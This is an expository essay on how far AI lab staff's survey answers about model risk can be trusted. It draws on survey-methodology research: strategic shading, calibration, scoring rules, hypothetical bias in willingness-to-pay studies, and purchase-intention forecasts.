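# Asking AI lab staff about risk: survey answers, conduct, and the gap between them

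## What a survey answer can and cannot show

Companies that build advanced AI models ask their own staff how capable the models are and how much harm they might do, and outside researchers ask the same people similar questions. Market researchers and economists have studied for decades how far survey answers depart from what respondents believe or later do. Suppose a survey asks an employee of an AI lab how likely it is that a particular model could replace a junior researcher within three months, and she answers 20%.

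Answers like hers already inform safety decisions. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, judged that one of them was not close to automating research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. More recently, in its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave most weight to its staff's experience of working with the model daily, which is still staff judgement, though not collected through a questionnaire.

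Her 20% may be wrong because she does not know the answer. Perhaps she has used the model for only two days and has never watched anyone give it a junior colleague's whole job. The question may also distort her answer. "Replace" could mean doing all of the job or most of it, and if the form offers only "likely" and "unlikely", she would choose the same option as someone who believes 2%. Or she may believe 40% but write 20%, because a higher figure might delay a release her team has worked on. This is shading, which means reporting a number other than the one believed because the report has consequences for the respondent.

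Honest error, bad questions and shading are hard to tell apart in practice. Engelberg and colleagues (2006) compared professional economic forecasters' single best numbers for growth or inflation with the full spreads of probabilities the same forecasters gave. The single numbers tended to be more optimistic than the middle of the forecasters' own spreads. Forecasters may interpret "your forecast" differently, which would be a fault of the question, or they may give optimistic headline numbers because those are good for business. The gap alone does not show which explanation is right.

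Researchers can partly separate the causes by changing one thing at a time. If they give a randomly chosen half of the respondents a different wording, any difference between the halves must come from the wording or from chance. If they make some answers anonymous and those answers differ from the rest, it becomes plausible that respondents shaded their answers. An error that persists through both changes is more likely to be honest. These tests are not conclusive. For example, when two wordings produce different answers, researchers learn that wording matters, but not which answer was closer to what respondents believe.

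### Preferences and beliefs

A stated preference is what a person says she would choose or pay. A revealed preference is what her actual choices imply that she wants. Economists long preferred the second kind of evidence, and taught their students that a good economist "believes what people do, not what they say", as the economist Charles Manski recalls in a review of the field, *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations* (2017). For preferences the comparison is at least possible. If a shopper says she would pay $10 for a mug, a researcher can offer her the mug at $10 and see what happens. (Consumers usually name more than they hand over.)

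The question about the junior researcher concerns a belief. Asking a person how likely something is, rather than what she wants, is called belief elicitation. Unlike with the mug, no purchase would show whether 20% was right.

A person's conduct depends on both what she wants and what she believes, so an observer needs to know one to infer the other from her conduct. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, illustrates this with a laboratory game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, both get nothing. Many proposers offer half. Experimenters took this as a sign that people like fairness, but a selfish proposer will also offer half if she expects lower offers to be rejected. Manski worked out the best offer for six hypothetical proposers, combining two sets of preferences with three sets of expectations. Four of the six offer exactly half,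 and two of those four care only about their own payoff.

An engineer who keeps working on a model at an AI lab may think it is harmless. He may also think it is dangerous and want careful people working on it, or he may like the salary. His decision to stay is therefore consistent with quite different estimates of the probability of disaster.

Manski's remedy is to ask people for probabilities directly. His later review cites considerable evidence that this works: respondents mostly give coherent and sensible numbers about well-defined events that matter to their lives. American teenagers, however, greatly overstated their chance of dying within the next year. Manski speculates that they confused how likely death is with how bad it would be. AI replacing a colleague would matter to a lab employee's life, but it is doubtful whether that event is well defined.

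### Calibration

A single probability is almost impossible to refute. If a forecaster gives rain a 30% chance, neither rain nor a dry day proves her wrong. But a checker can compare many of her forecasts with what happened. If she gave a 30% chance on ten separate occasions and the event happened on three of them, her forecasts match the outcomes. This agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen is called calibration.

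Ten cases are still very few. If a forecaster correctly gives each of ten events a 30% chance, exactly three will happen only about 27% of the time, and one or none will happen about 15% of the time. Small samples are also a problem in real records. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) reproduces a table from 1920 that groups 123 rain forecasts by the probability given. Fifteen of them were between 40% and 49%, and it rained on eight of those occasions, or 53%. That looks like slight underestimation, but with one fewer rainy day the figure would have been 47%, which is within the forecast range.

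Calibration alone also does not make forecasts informative. Suppose it rains every second day. One forecaster says 50% every morning, while another alternates between 0% and 100% and is always right. Both are calibrated over time, as *Calibeating* (2022) points out with a similar example, but only the second helps people decide whether to take an umbrella. *On Individual Risk* (2014) accordingly treats overall calibration as a minimal "sanity check". Failing it discredits a forecaster, but a forecaster who passes may still know little about the case at hand.

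Outcomes matter for honesty too. Once the outcome is known, a researcher can pay respondents by a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which stating one's true probability maximises expected reward. The commonest version charges a penalty equal to the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If a respondent believes q and reports p, her expected penalty is

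q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

She controls only the first term on the right, and it vanishes when p = q. So telling the truth is her best policy.

Now suppose that reporting a higher probability brings her more awkwardness or delay, and that this penalty equals c times p on the same scale. Her best report falls to q − c/2, so with a true belief of 40% and c = 0.4, she writes 20%. The problem is worse in an ordinary staff survey than the formula suggests, because there is no scoring to offset the private penalty and only her honesty keeps her answer near her belief.

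Experimenters regularly use scoring rules in the laboratory, but survey researchers do not because, as Manski notes, the rules require someone to verify what happened, which is typically impossible in surveys. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) belongs to a literature on ways around this problem. One family of methods, peer prediction, pays respondents according to how their answers relate to other people's. Such payments can give respondents a reason to be candid, but they do not show whether a candid belief is correct.

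Answers to the question about whether a model could replace a junior researcher can, in principle, be checked after three months. But "could replace" describes an ability, which may go unnoticed unless somebody builds the tools and seriously tries to use the model in that role. Even a lab that asked the question at every release would gather only a handful of cases a year, all about closely related models.

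### Events that happen once

There may be no cases against which to check a forecast of catastrophe. Suppose an expert gives a 1% chance to each of fifty unrelated disasters, and none of them occurs. That outcome had a 61% chance if the true probability of each disaster was 1%, and a 22% chance if it was 3%, so it barely helps distinguish the two estimates. A forecast of human extinction is even harder to check, because extinction can happen only once and people can score the forecast only if it hasn't happened.

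What remains is to examine the reasoning behind the number. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that an expert who calculates a tiny probability has really calculated the probability given that her argument is sound. The full probability has a second part:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed).

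Suppose an expert's argument puts a risk at one in a million, but one in a thousand such arguments contains a serious flaw, and the risk is 1% when the argument is flawed. The total risk is then about eleven in a million. Nearly all of it comes from the chance of a mistake, which the expert's figure does not include. A lab employee's very low risk estimate is therefore only as reliable as the argument behind it, however sincerely she believes it.

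Some critics conclude that governments should disregard such numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, describe them as speculation dressed up by "pseudo-quantification". *Big Bang, Low Bar*, a 2023 paper, argues instead that there is no alternative to rough expert judgement when a decision is unavoidable and doing nothing is one of the options. It points out that engineers who warned about the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large trials to draw on either.

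These positions are closer than they sound. A decision-maker can take an engineer's alarm seriously, and ask what prompted it, without treating "10%" as meaningfully different from "5%". The critics are most convincing when they object to fine comparisons between numbers and to using a low number as proof of safety. Their case against asking at all is weaker, because a company that does not ask its staff will still decide whether to release the model.

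### When everyone agrees

Asking more people helps much more when their mistakes are independent than when they are shared. The average of 16 independent guesses typically misses by a quarter as much as a single guess. But suppose half of the variance in each person's error comes from something they all share, such as having seen the same flattering demonstration or read the same flawed argument. The average of 16 guesses then misses by about 73% as much as a single guess, and adding respondents can't bring that below about 71%. People who work in the same building on the same model probably share many sources of error.

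People answering ordinary surveys sometimes err in the same direction. In a 1994 survey, American men put their chance of being burgled in the coming year at 16% on average, while 5% of them had been burgled in the previous year. For women the figures were 17% and 3%. Manski, who ran the analysis with a colleague, found no convincing explanation. General pessimism does not explain the gap, because the respondents were not pessimistic about losing their jobs or health insurance. Averaging the answers would have given a stable estimate about three to six times too high.

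### Wording, approval and missing answers

A framing effect occurs when the wording, order or response scale of questions changes the answers, even though the subject is the same. Asking staff which junior tasks the model "still cannot do" may produce a lower estimate of its abilities than asking which tasks it has mastered, even if neither question contains anything false.

The response scale deserves particular suspicion because it looks neutral. Manski gives the example of an official American survey that asked women whether they expected to have more children and accepted "yes", "no" or "uncertain", so they could not say how uncertain they were. Letting people write in a percentage is better, though respondents round, and some seem to write 50 to mean they have no idea. In one follow-up, 552 people gave their chance of living to 75 and then explained what they had meant by the number.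 More than half had rounded or approximated. Those with a range in mind gave one nearly 18 percentage points wide on average. A lab employee's "20%" may well be just as imprecise.

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give the answer that one's audience approves of. It overlaps with shading, but a respondent can do it without intending to mislead. In an AI lab, the approved answer is not obvious in advance. A manager with a launch date may want to hear that the model is harmless, while colleagues who joined the company because they were worried about AI may think better of someone who takes the danger seriously.

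Non-response bias arises when the people who answer a survey differ from those who don't on the matter being surveyed. The overall result will then be misleading even if every answer is honest and well informed. In a lab with 200 researchers, for example, half might put a certain risk at 10% and half at 40%, for an average of 25%. If 20 of the less worried group and 60 of the more worried group reply, the survey average will be 32.5%. Surveying ten times as many people would not correct this if the more worried researchers were still three times as likely to reply.

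## Hypothetical and real willingness to pay

Courts and governments sometimes need to know what an unspoiled coastline is worth to the public. Economists turned to surveys that ask people what they would pay for such goods, but researchers can't check the answers by offering to sell the coastline, as they could with a mug. Since the 1970s, economists have also run experiments comparing the amounts people state with what they actually pay. These experiments measure the gap between words and conduct unusually cleanly because researchers can ask one group for money and another only what it would pay.

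### Pricing an oil spill

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled oil into Prince William Sound. Some of the losses were fairly easy to price. Fishermen could count their lost catch, and the economist Jerry Hausman and two colleagues later valued the lost days of recreation at about $4 million. But many Americans who would never visit the Sound also minded the damage. Economists call the value that such people put on a place its passive-use value. It doesn't show up in market data, because these people buy no fish, boat trips or hotel rooms there.

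Contingent valuation tries to measure this value with a survey. An interviewer describes a harm, a programme that would prevent it, and how households would pay. The interviewer then asks for the most the respondent would pay, or for a vote on the programme at a stated cost. Alaska commissioned such a study after the spill, with a 39-page questionnaire and another 24 pages of maps, photographs and cards. The researchers estimated that the American public would pay about $3 billion to avoid a similar spill. Carson, who led the economic part of the government's damage assessment, writes in *Contingent Valuation* (2012) that Exxon saw the results and settled for about $3 billion. The match between the two sums proves little, because about $2 billion of Exxon's total was spending on the spill response and restoration, and no court ever decided whether the survey was acceptable evidence.

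Exxon had sponsored its own research, which found the method unreliable. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write rules for assessing the damage from future spills, asked a panel of six experts to judge whether the method was reliable. Two Nobel laureates in economics, Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, chaired the panel.

Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, took the criticisms seriously but judged that careful surveys could produce estimates "reliable enough to be the starting point of a judicial process". In one study, people said they would pay as much on average to save 2,000 birds from oil-filled ponds as to save 200,000. Respondents also seemed to forget that they had other uses for their money, and a household that offered $50 for every environmental problem would soon have promised much of its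 income.

The panel said that researchers conducting a careful survey should draw a random sample and preferably interview people face to face, because someone who receives a questionnaire by post can read it first and reply only if the subject matters to her. They should remind respondents of their budgets and of similar places that remain undamaged, let them decline to vote, and ask why they voted as they did. They could also have some respondents drop a written vote into a sealed box, to test whether people were trying to please the interviewer. When it was unclear which design to use, the panel wanted researchers to choose the one that would produce the lower estimate of willingness to pay.

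The panel also preferred a yes-or-no vote at a stated price to an open question about the most a person would pay. People rarely have to put a dollar figure on a public good, so small details of the description can sway their answers. They can also name a huge sum as "a costless way to make a point", and the panel thought respondents were more likely to do this the more seriously they took the question.

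### Measuring the gap

Hypothetical bias is the difference between the value people state when no real money is involved and the value they show when it is. In the cleanest design, researchers ask two similar groups the same question and collect money from only one.

Arrow and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind that Duffield and Patterson ran in 1991. The Montana Nature Conservancy could spend donations on keeping enough water flowing in two Montana rivers where two rare kinds of fish spawned. The researchers asked one sample whether they would contribute and gave a parallel sample the chance to contribute on the spot. More people replied, and more were willing to give, when the contribution was hypothetical. But the average sum hardly differed between those who said they would give and those who gave.

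The gap between hypothetical and real giving can look large or small depending on whether researchers compare total or average gifts. Suppose they write to 1,000 people in each group. In the hypothetical group, 200 people promise an average of $25, or $5,000 in all. In the cash group, 80 people send an average of $24, or $1,920 in all. The promised amount is 2.6 times the real amount per person contacted, but only 1.04 times per contributor.

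The gap in Montana was therefore mostly in whether people would give at all. Some respondents may have said yes because it was a free way to show support for the fish. Others may have expected to give and changed their minds only when they had to pay. The comparison cannot separate these groups, so it does not show how much of the gap was honest error.

### Why the reviews disagree

Researchers have made hundreds of such comparisons, and the reviews that pool them reach quite different results. In 2001 List and Gallet found that people overstated their values by a factor of about three. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2003), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, rechecked that work and assembled a new set of comparisons, published in final form in 2005. Kanya, Saghera and colleagues (2019), in *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, approached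 the question from health economics. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, covered only goods that people buy in shops, while Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2020), in *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias*, covered both public and private goods.

The ratios below divide the stated value by the real one, so 1 means no gap.

| Review | Studies | Comparisons | Simple average | Median or pooled estimate |
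|---|---|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | 29 | 58 | about 3 | |
| Murphy and colleagues | 28 | 83 | 2.60 | 1.35 (median) |
| Kanya and colleagues | 50 papers | 159 | 3.2 | 1.79 (pooled) |
| Atozou and colleagues | 87 | 462 | 2.11 | 1.41 (median) |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 77 | 115 | | 1.21 (pooled) |

Much of the disagreement is between the last two columns. Imagine nine experiments with ratios of 0.85, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.35, 1.5, 1.8, 2.2 and 16. The mean is 3 and the median is 1.35. Both figures are correct, but none of the nine experiments found that people overstate threefold, and without the last one the mean would be below 1.4. A ratio of 16 can come from modest sums, such as when people say they would pay $8 for something and then pay 50 cents.

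Real data look much like this. The ratios that Murphy and colleagues collected range from 0.76 to 25.08, and removing the largest would lower the mean from 2.60 to about 2.33. Reviewers can also average the logarithms of the ratios, which reduces the influence of extreme values. For the nine invented experiments, this method gives about 1.74. It is usually used with the measure Schmidt and Bijmolt chose, which may be one reason their figure is so low.

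The reviewers also counted different things. Murphy and colleagues rechecked the papers behind the factor of three and found 16 apparent coding errors, but correcting them did not change the main conclusions. Two extreme ratios, 28.20 and 25.79, mattered more. Both came from one study that asked people how much compensation they would want for giving something up. The study used an open question for the hypothetical amounts and an auction for the real ones, so the ratios mix the effect of real money with the effect of a different way of asking. If List and Gallet's factor is a simple average, dropping these two ratios would lower it to a little over two.

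Such mismatches are common. Kanya and colleagues found substantial design differences between the hypothetical and real halves of the comparisons they reviewed, and concluded that the evidence on the validity of stated values is more mixed than researchers had portrayed it. Some of the apparent gap between what people say they would pay and what they do pay comes from differences between the two questions.

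Murphy and colleagues avoided the problem by accepting only comparisons that used the same method on both sides. They also needed dollar values, so they left out 13 studies that reported only what share of people said yes and what share paid. Their median may therefore be less informative about yes-or-no questions, the format the NOAA panel recommended.

It is less clear what makes the gap larger or smaller. Several reviews found less overstatement for private goods than for public ones, but a 2017 review found more. Murphy and colleagues found less overstatement when people chose between options than when they named an amount. Schmidt and Bijmolt found more overstatement with indirect methods, which infer a price from people's choices between products, than with direct questions about price, contrary to what marketing researchers had generally assumed. The two reviews sorted their methods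 differently and covered different goods, so they do not flatly contradict each other, but neither establishes a general rule that people overstate less when choosing than when naming an amount.

The two reviews do agree that the gap grows with the sum involved. Murphy and colleagues predict almost no overstatement at a stated $10 and a ratio of stated to real payment of 2 at $32.50. But their simplest model gives a ratio of 1.84 at a stated $7.18, so the finding that the gap grows deserves more trust than the specific ratios.

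People sometimes understate their willingness to pay. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, a review of this literature by Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, quotes a paper reporting that most travel studies find people value saving time less in surveys than their actual journeys imply. Haghani and colleagues also point out that researchers have rarely used natural behaviour as the benchmark. Among the choice experiments they reviewed, 39 evaluations compared hypothetical answers with another controlled experiment that had more realistic stakes, and only seven used choices that people made without knowing anyone was watching.

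With so much variation, no single discount can correct a new survey. Dividing by 1.4 would be about right for a typical comparison but badly wrong for many others. The NOAA panel also saw no mechanical way to correct answers. It suggested asking people to compare a spill with a few standard spills that experts had already valued. Its reason was that market researchers had found that surveys measure relative demand better than absolute demand. A respondent may well know that one spill seems much worse to her than another, even if her dollar figure for either is little more than a guess.

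### Three remedies and their measured effects

To prevent overstatement, some researchers read out a cheap-talk script before the question, a short passage warning that more people say yes in surveys than when the payment is real. Others correct the answers afterwards with a certainty follow-up, in which respondents who said yes rate how sure they are, and the researchers count an unsure yes as a no. Researchers can also attach real stakes to the answer, for example by making the vote binding or giving it some chance of influencing what happens.

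In the data of Atozou and colleagues, comparisons that used some remedy show much smaller gaps, with a median ratio of 1.08 and a mean of 1.42, against 1.58 and 2.52 for the rest. But nobody assigned the remedies to studies at random. They came into use as survey methods were improving generally, so other changes may explain some of the difference.

In *Meta-Analysis of the Probability of Disparity between Actual and Hypothetical Valuation Responses*, Little, Broadbent and Berrens tried to separate the effects of the remedies from those of other study features. They looked only at whether each comparison reported a significant gap, so they could include studies that recorded yes-or-no answers rather than dollar values. About 60% of the comparisons in their 96 studies showed a gap. With the other recorded features held constant, a cheap-talk script lowered the probability of a gap by about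 44 percentage points, and a certainty correction lowered it by 68. These effects are large, but a study with few participants can miss a gap that exists, and the figures do not show how much smaller the gaps became.

Another weakness of the certainty correction is that researchers need data on real payments to find the right cut-off. Suppose 50 out of 100 people say they would pay $20, and rate their certainty from 1 to 10. Forty of them give a rating of at least 7, thirty give at least 8, and fifteen give 10. If 30 people in a matching group really pay, the researchers can match that number exactly by counting only ratings of 8 and above. Loomis (2014), in *Strategies for Overcoming Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Surveys*, notes that such scales can bring stated amounts down to actual cash contributions. But someone valuing a coastline has no payments to compare against, and must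 use a cut-off from another study and hope it fits.

Carson and Groves (2011), in *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*, criticize cheap talk scripts, which tell respondents that other people say yes and then don't pay. A respondent who hears this may conclude, for example, that the buyers were disappointed with what they got or that it is possible to avoid paying. Either conclusion changes what she thinks the offer is, and the second could make her more likely to say yes. They see more merit in a milder script that only asks people to consider their budgets. Even that script stresses the cost and leaves out the benefit, so it could push answers below what people would actually pay. Researchers who expect overstatement tend to treat any fall in the stated amounts as an improvement, but they need to compare the answers with real payments to know whether the script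 has made people more accurate or only more cautious.

Haghani and colleagues still recommend using at least one remedy as standard practice, such as an oath to tell the truth or extra time to think. They judge the remedies effective overall, with some variation. The recommendation seems reasonable for surveys in which people overstate through inattention, but a scripted request to answer carefully is less likely to stop someone who is exaggerating on purpose.

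### When respondents think the survey counts

Richard Carson and Theodore Groves set out a theory of deliberate answers in *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions* (2007). They start by rejecting the word "hypothetical" because it covers two very different situations. A question is consequential if the respondent thinks her answer might influence a decision and cares how that decision turns out. If either condition fails, the question is inconsequential. Every answer then serves her equally well, so economic theory can't predict which she will give.

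In many laboratory experiments, the organisers tell one group, often students, that nothing depends on their answers. Respondents to a large survey that a government agency pays for, by contrast, can work out that the agency will probably use it. Carson and Groves therefore call the laboratory comparisons "completely useless" as evidence about consequential questions. This goes too far for surveys whose respondents suspect that nobody will read the results, but it is a fair objection to applying a laboratory ratio to every survey.

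Believing that the survey matters does not by itself make people truthful. It gives them a reason to choose whichever answer is most likely to get them what they want. For a public good, which everybody receives if anybody does, the truth is always a respondent's best answer under these conditions:

- She believes that a yes makes the plan more likely to go ahead, and she cares whether it does.
- The question offers one plan at one price, which she can only accept or refuse.
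- If the plan goes ahead she will have to pay, whatever she answered.
- Her answer has no effect on what anyone offers her later.

Suppose the plan is worth v dollars to her and would cost her c dollars, and her yes raises the chance that it goes ahead by d. Compared with saying no, saying yes then brings her an expected gain of

d × (v − c).

If the plan costs $60 and is worth $80 to her, the gain is positive and she should say yes. If it is worth $40, she should say no. The better answer is the same for any d above zero, so even a slight chance of influence is enough in theory. When d is zero, the whole expression is zero and she has no reason to prefer either answer.

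Each condition removes a reason to answer untruthfully. If the question is open-ended and the government will go ahead when the average answer exceeds $60, the respondent who values the plan at $80 can write $1,000, which helps to raise the average and costs her nothing extra. If she suspects that refusing $60 will bring an offer of $40, she may refuse a price she would have been glad to pay. If the form has three options and she thinks her favourite cannot win, she may choose her second favourite to keep out the one she likes least, as voters do in three-candidate elections.

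Voluntary donations break the rule that everyone pays. Someone who wants more water in a Montana river has a reason to tell a survey that she would contribute, because that encourages the charity to start a campaign. Once it starts, she has a reason to keep her money and let others give. So her survey answer may overstate what the river is worth to her, and her donation may understate it. Carson finds it more puzzling that the gap between promises and donations is not wider. If he is right, the experiments with donations do not measure the survey's error, because the donations are also an inaccurate measure of value.

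The theory can also predict which way people will shade. Asked about a product that no shop sells yet, people gain by sounding keen, since they can decide later whether to buy it. For a product already on sale, they gain by sounding reluctant, since that may bring the price down. Carson reports that surveys do tend to miss in these opposite directions, which a general habit of exaggeration would not explain. (What people say about their chances of buying has its own large body of evidence.)

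Field experiments give the theory some support. In *Truth in Consequentiality*, Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012) varied the stakes of choices about public goods, from financially binding decisions to ones with no direct financial consequences. They found that surveys can produce truthful answers if respondents see more than a weak chance of influencing policy. Under the simple formula, any chance above zero is enough, so people may need more reason to take a question seriously than the theory assumes. In *Consequentiality*, Carson, Groves and List (2014) ran a field experiment in which people voted on whether to provide a public good, and the results also fitted the theory.

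The pooled evidence only partly fits the theory. Little and colleagues found that referendum questions about public goods were 31 percentage points less likely to show a significant gap than yes-or-no questions about private goods, as the theory would suggest. But open questions about public goods, which should invite exaggeration, were 34 points less likely to show one, though the statistical support for this result was weaker.

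The truthful format also needs a large sample, because each answer reveals little. A yes at $60 shows only that the plan is worth at least $60 to the respondent, who might have paid $61 or $600. Researchers must ask different people about different prices and estimate the plan's value from the combined answers. The NOAA panel estimated that even with 1,000 respondents, the result of a single yes-or-no question has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. Carson and Groves accept that researchers may sometimes do better with a question that collects more information but gives people some reason to misstate their values, provided the researchers can work out in which direction.

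If a company tells its staff that their answers will feed into a safety decision, its question is consequential. But if it asks for an open-ended number or percentage, the question fails most of the conditions under which the truth is their best answer. A yes-or-no vote on extra safeguards would come closer to meeting those conditions, although it would measure what the staff want rather than what they believe.

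### Hausman against Carson

In 2012 one issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* carried opposing assessments of contingent valuation by Carson and Jerry Hausman. Carson had worked for the government side in the *Exxon Valdez* case, and Hausman had edited the volume of research that Exxon sponsored.

Hausman (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, called the method hopeless. He argued that people still overstated what they would pay and still demanded far more to give something up than they would pay to get it. He thought a more stubborn problem was that answers barely changed with the amount of the good on offer. He concluded that many respondents had no settled value for the good and were "inventing their answers on the fly". He wanted governments to give the surveys no weight.

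Hausman set an adding-up test as a condition for reconsidering. One group states what it would pay to save one coastline, for example $30. A second group is told that this coastline is already safe and states what it would pay to save another, for example $25. A third group, asked about both together, should then offer about $55. Hausman expected the third group to offer little more than a group asked about only one.

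Carson objected that this test asks the second group to imagine both that the first coastline is safe and that they have already paid for it. He added that people failed a similar test in an experiment with coffee and pizza, which they buy all the time. That result is a good reason not to blame surveys alone, but it hardly makes the survey answers more dependable.

Carson had a stronger reply about the birds, which was that respondents had also learned what share of the population was at stake. It was "much less than 1%" for the smallest number of birds and "about 2%" for the largest, so even an ecologist might have seen little difference. When another researcher repeated the study with 1% and 10% of the population, people offered significantly more for the larger share. Carson also counted 30 tests in which people did respond to the amount on offer. In two large surveys, one American and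 one Australian, respondents said they would pay almost twice as much for the larger of two programmes. Such results rule out the claim that respondents always ignore quantity, though they do not show that "almost twice" was the right response.

On overstatement, Carson cited a review of 616 comparisons between survey values and values that economists had inferred from conduct, such as how far people travel to a fishing site. The survey values averaged 0.89 times the inferred ones. But the inferred values are themselves estimates that depend on how the economist models the trips, which is partly why Murphy and colleagues preferred cash experiments. Carson also acknowledged a clear publication bias toward comparisons that found either close agreement or a very large gap. The few American surveys that closely matched the wording of a real ballot measure predicted the votes well. They are better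 evidence for his side because the votes were real decisions in the format his theory recommends.

Carson and Hausman also disagreed about what to do without a survey. Carson argued that leaving out a hard-to-measure value amounts to setting it at zero. Hausman replied that "no number" was still better than a bad one, since courts could look at the cost of restoring a damaged area and Congress would have to make the political choice anyway. Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013) answered Hausman in detail in *From Hopeless to Curious?* but did not claim to have settled the debate in favour of the surveys.

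Carson's evidence rebuts the charge that respondents exaggerate their values better than the charge that they make them up. The right format gives a respondent good reason to report her value truthfully. But if she had never thought about the coastline before the interview, she may have no value to report, however good the incentive.

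## Purchase intentions and later purchases

Market researchers ask people what they plan to buy and can check later whether they bought it. Most households know how old their car is and whether they can afford another, whereas few people have ever thought about the price of a coastline. Some of these surveys ask for a probability, which makes them the market research most similar to a lab's questions about risk.

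Morwitz (2012), in *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and their Behavior*, cites a study in which 70 to 90% of market research firms' clients said they regularly measured and used purchase intentions. Respondents usually rate how likely they are to buy a product within some number of months, choosing one of five answers from "definitely will buy" to "definitely will not buy". Their answers correlate imperfectly with later purchases. For example, someone who fully intends to buy a car may not buy one if she loses her job, and someone with no such plan may need one after crashing the old one.

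### The people who said no

By the early 1960s the US Census Bureau was regularly asking households whether they intended to buy a car. The economist F. Thomas Juster wanted to know why such surveys forecast sales so poorly. Juster (1966), in *Predictions Based on Consumer Surveys*, split the share of all households that buy, x, into two parts:

x = pr + (1 − p)s.

Here p is the share of households that say they intend to buy, r is the share of those households that buy, and s is the share of the other households that buy.

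Suppose 10% of households say they intend to buy a car and 40% of them do, while 10% of the others also buy one. The overall rate is 13%, and nine of those 13 points come from households that said they didn't intend to buy. If loans become cheaper and the rate among these households rises to 12%, total purchases go up by about 14%, even though stated intentions haven't changed. Juster found that in practice too, households without a stated intention made most of the purchases and accounted for most of the change in sales over time.

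This is compatible with Morwitz's remark that people who plan to buy depart from their answers more often than people who don't plan to. In the example, 60% of the people who plan to buy don't, and only 10% of the others do buy, but there are nine times as many of the others.

Juster argued that a stated intention reflects a judgment of probability. A household says yes if its chance of buying is above its own cut-off, so two households that both have a 30% chance may give opposite answers. A "no" can therefore mean anything from "never" to "quite possibly". He proposed asking households for the probability itself.

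### The 11-point scale

The first attempts at such a question worked poorly. Researchers showed 97 households a card called a "Plan-o-meter", a 0-to-10 scale with words only at the two ends and the middle, and the answers clustered at those three points. In a Detroit suburb, the Census Bureau tried a card with a description at every step, but too many people chose the middle one, "About even chance (50-50)", which was the only description that contained numbers.

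For the main test, in July 1964, every step on the scale had both words and a number. The top was "Certain, practically certain (99 in 100)", the middle became "Fairly good possibility (5 in 10)", and the bottom was "No chance, almost no chance (1 in 100)". Answers no longer piled up in the middle, so some of the earlier answers of 50 evidently came from the card rather than from what people believed.

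In the study Juster (1966) describes in *Empirical Evidence*, interviewers returned to about 800 households a few days after the ordinary intentions survey, gave them some practice with the scale, and asked for their chances of buying a car within 6, 12 and 24 months. In January 1965 the interviewers came back to find out what the households had bought. Because the same households answered both kinds of question, differences between households could not explain why one kind predicted better.

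The old question separated likely buyers from unlikely ones. About half of the households that planned to buy a car within six months did so, compared with 11% of those with no plan. But households with stronger intentions were not clearly more likely to buy. In the "definite" group 42% bought a car, compared with 57% of the "probable" group and 50% of the "maybe" group, though these groups were so small that the order means little. The probabilities were most useful among the 300 households with no plan to buy. Of these, the 180 that had chosen the lowest step for all three periods bought eight cars, while the other 120 bought 24. About 10% of the whole sample had answered "don't know" to the intentions question, and Juster (1966), in *Introduction and Summary*, notes that all of them gave a probability.

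Overall, the probabilities explained about 17% of the variation in which households bought cars (a correlation of about 0.42), and the intentions explained 9% (a correlation of about 0.30). Adding the intentions to the probabilities did not improve the prediction. For appliances such as refrigerators, the probabilities again predicted purchases better, but adding the intentions did improve the prediction.

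A correlation as low as 0.42 between stated probabilities and events does not show that the respondents were wrong. As Juster points out, no probability can fully explain an outcome that either happens or doesn't. Suppose half of all households have a 10% chance of buying, the other half have a 30% chance, and every household reports its chance exactly. Their answers would explain only about 6% of the variation in purchases, a correlation of 0.25.

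One of Juster's comparisons overstates the scale's advantage. Households with any intention to buy a car within a year made 37% of the car purchases, while those that placed their chance of buying within six months above the scale's lowest step made 58%. But the second group was larger, and a larger group will usually include more buyers even if it is poorly chosen. If the "don't know" households are counted as intenders, each group makes up about a quarter of the sample and the intenders' share of purchases rises to 52%, much closer to the scale's 58%. The scale did more to rank households by how likely they were to buy than to find buyers whom this broader count would have missed.

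The households also underestimated how likely they were to buy a car. Their average stated chance of buying one within six months was 12%, but 17% did, even though a strike had made new cars scarce. In the willingness-to-pay experiments, by contrast, people usually promised more than they paid. Changing the question improved the results even though the same households answered, which suggests that much of the older surveys' failure came from the question they used. The remaining underestimate looks more like honest error, since nobody was trying to sell these households a car and they had little reason to shade their answers.

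### New products and distant dates

Stated intentions predict some purchases better than others. In the 2007 published version of their 1997 paper, *When Do Purchase Intentions Predict Sales?*, Morwitz, Steckel and Gupta reported that intentions were more strongly correlated with purchases for existing products than for new ones, for durable goods than for non-durable ones, and over short periods than over long ones. A plausible reason is that a household planning to replace its washing machine next month knows what the machine does, has thought about the cost, and has little time for its plans to change.

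Novelty may also reduce follow-through more as the delay grows. Alexander (2008) ran three field studies comparing "really new" products with improved versions of familiar ones. People formed fewer long-term intentions to buy the really new products and followed through on those intentions less often. The difference in follow-through grew with time.

The type of product can change the shape of the relationship between stated intentions and purchases, as well as its strength. *On the Reliability and Predictive Validity of Purchase Intention Measures* re-analysed several sets of data and found a straight-line relationship for durable goods but a threshold in the ratings for branded packaged goods. A rise from 2 to 3 on a ten-point scale would therefore predict more sales of refrigerators, but for soap it might fall below the threshold and predict no change in sales.

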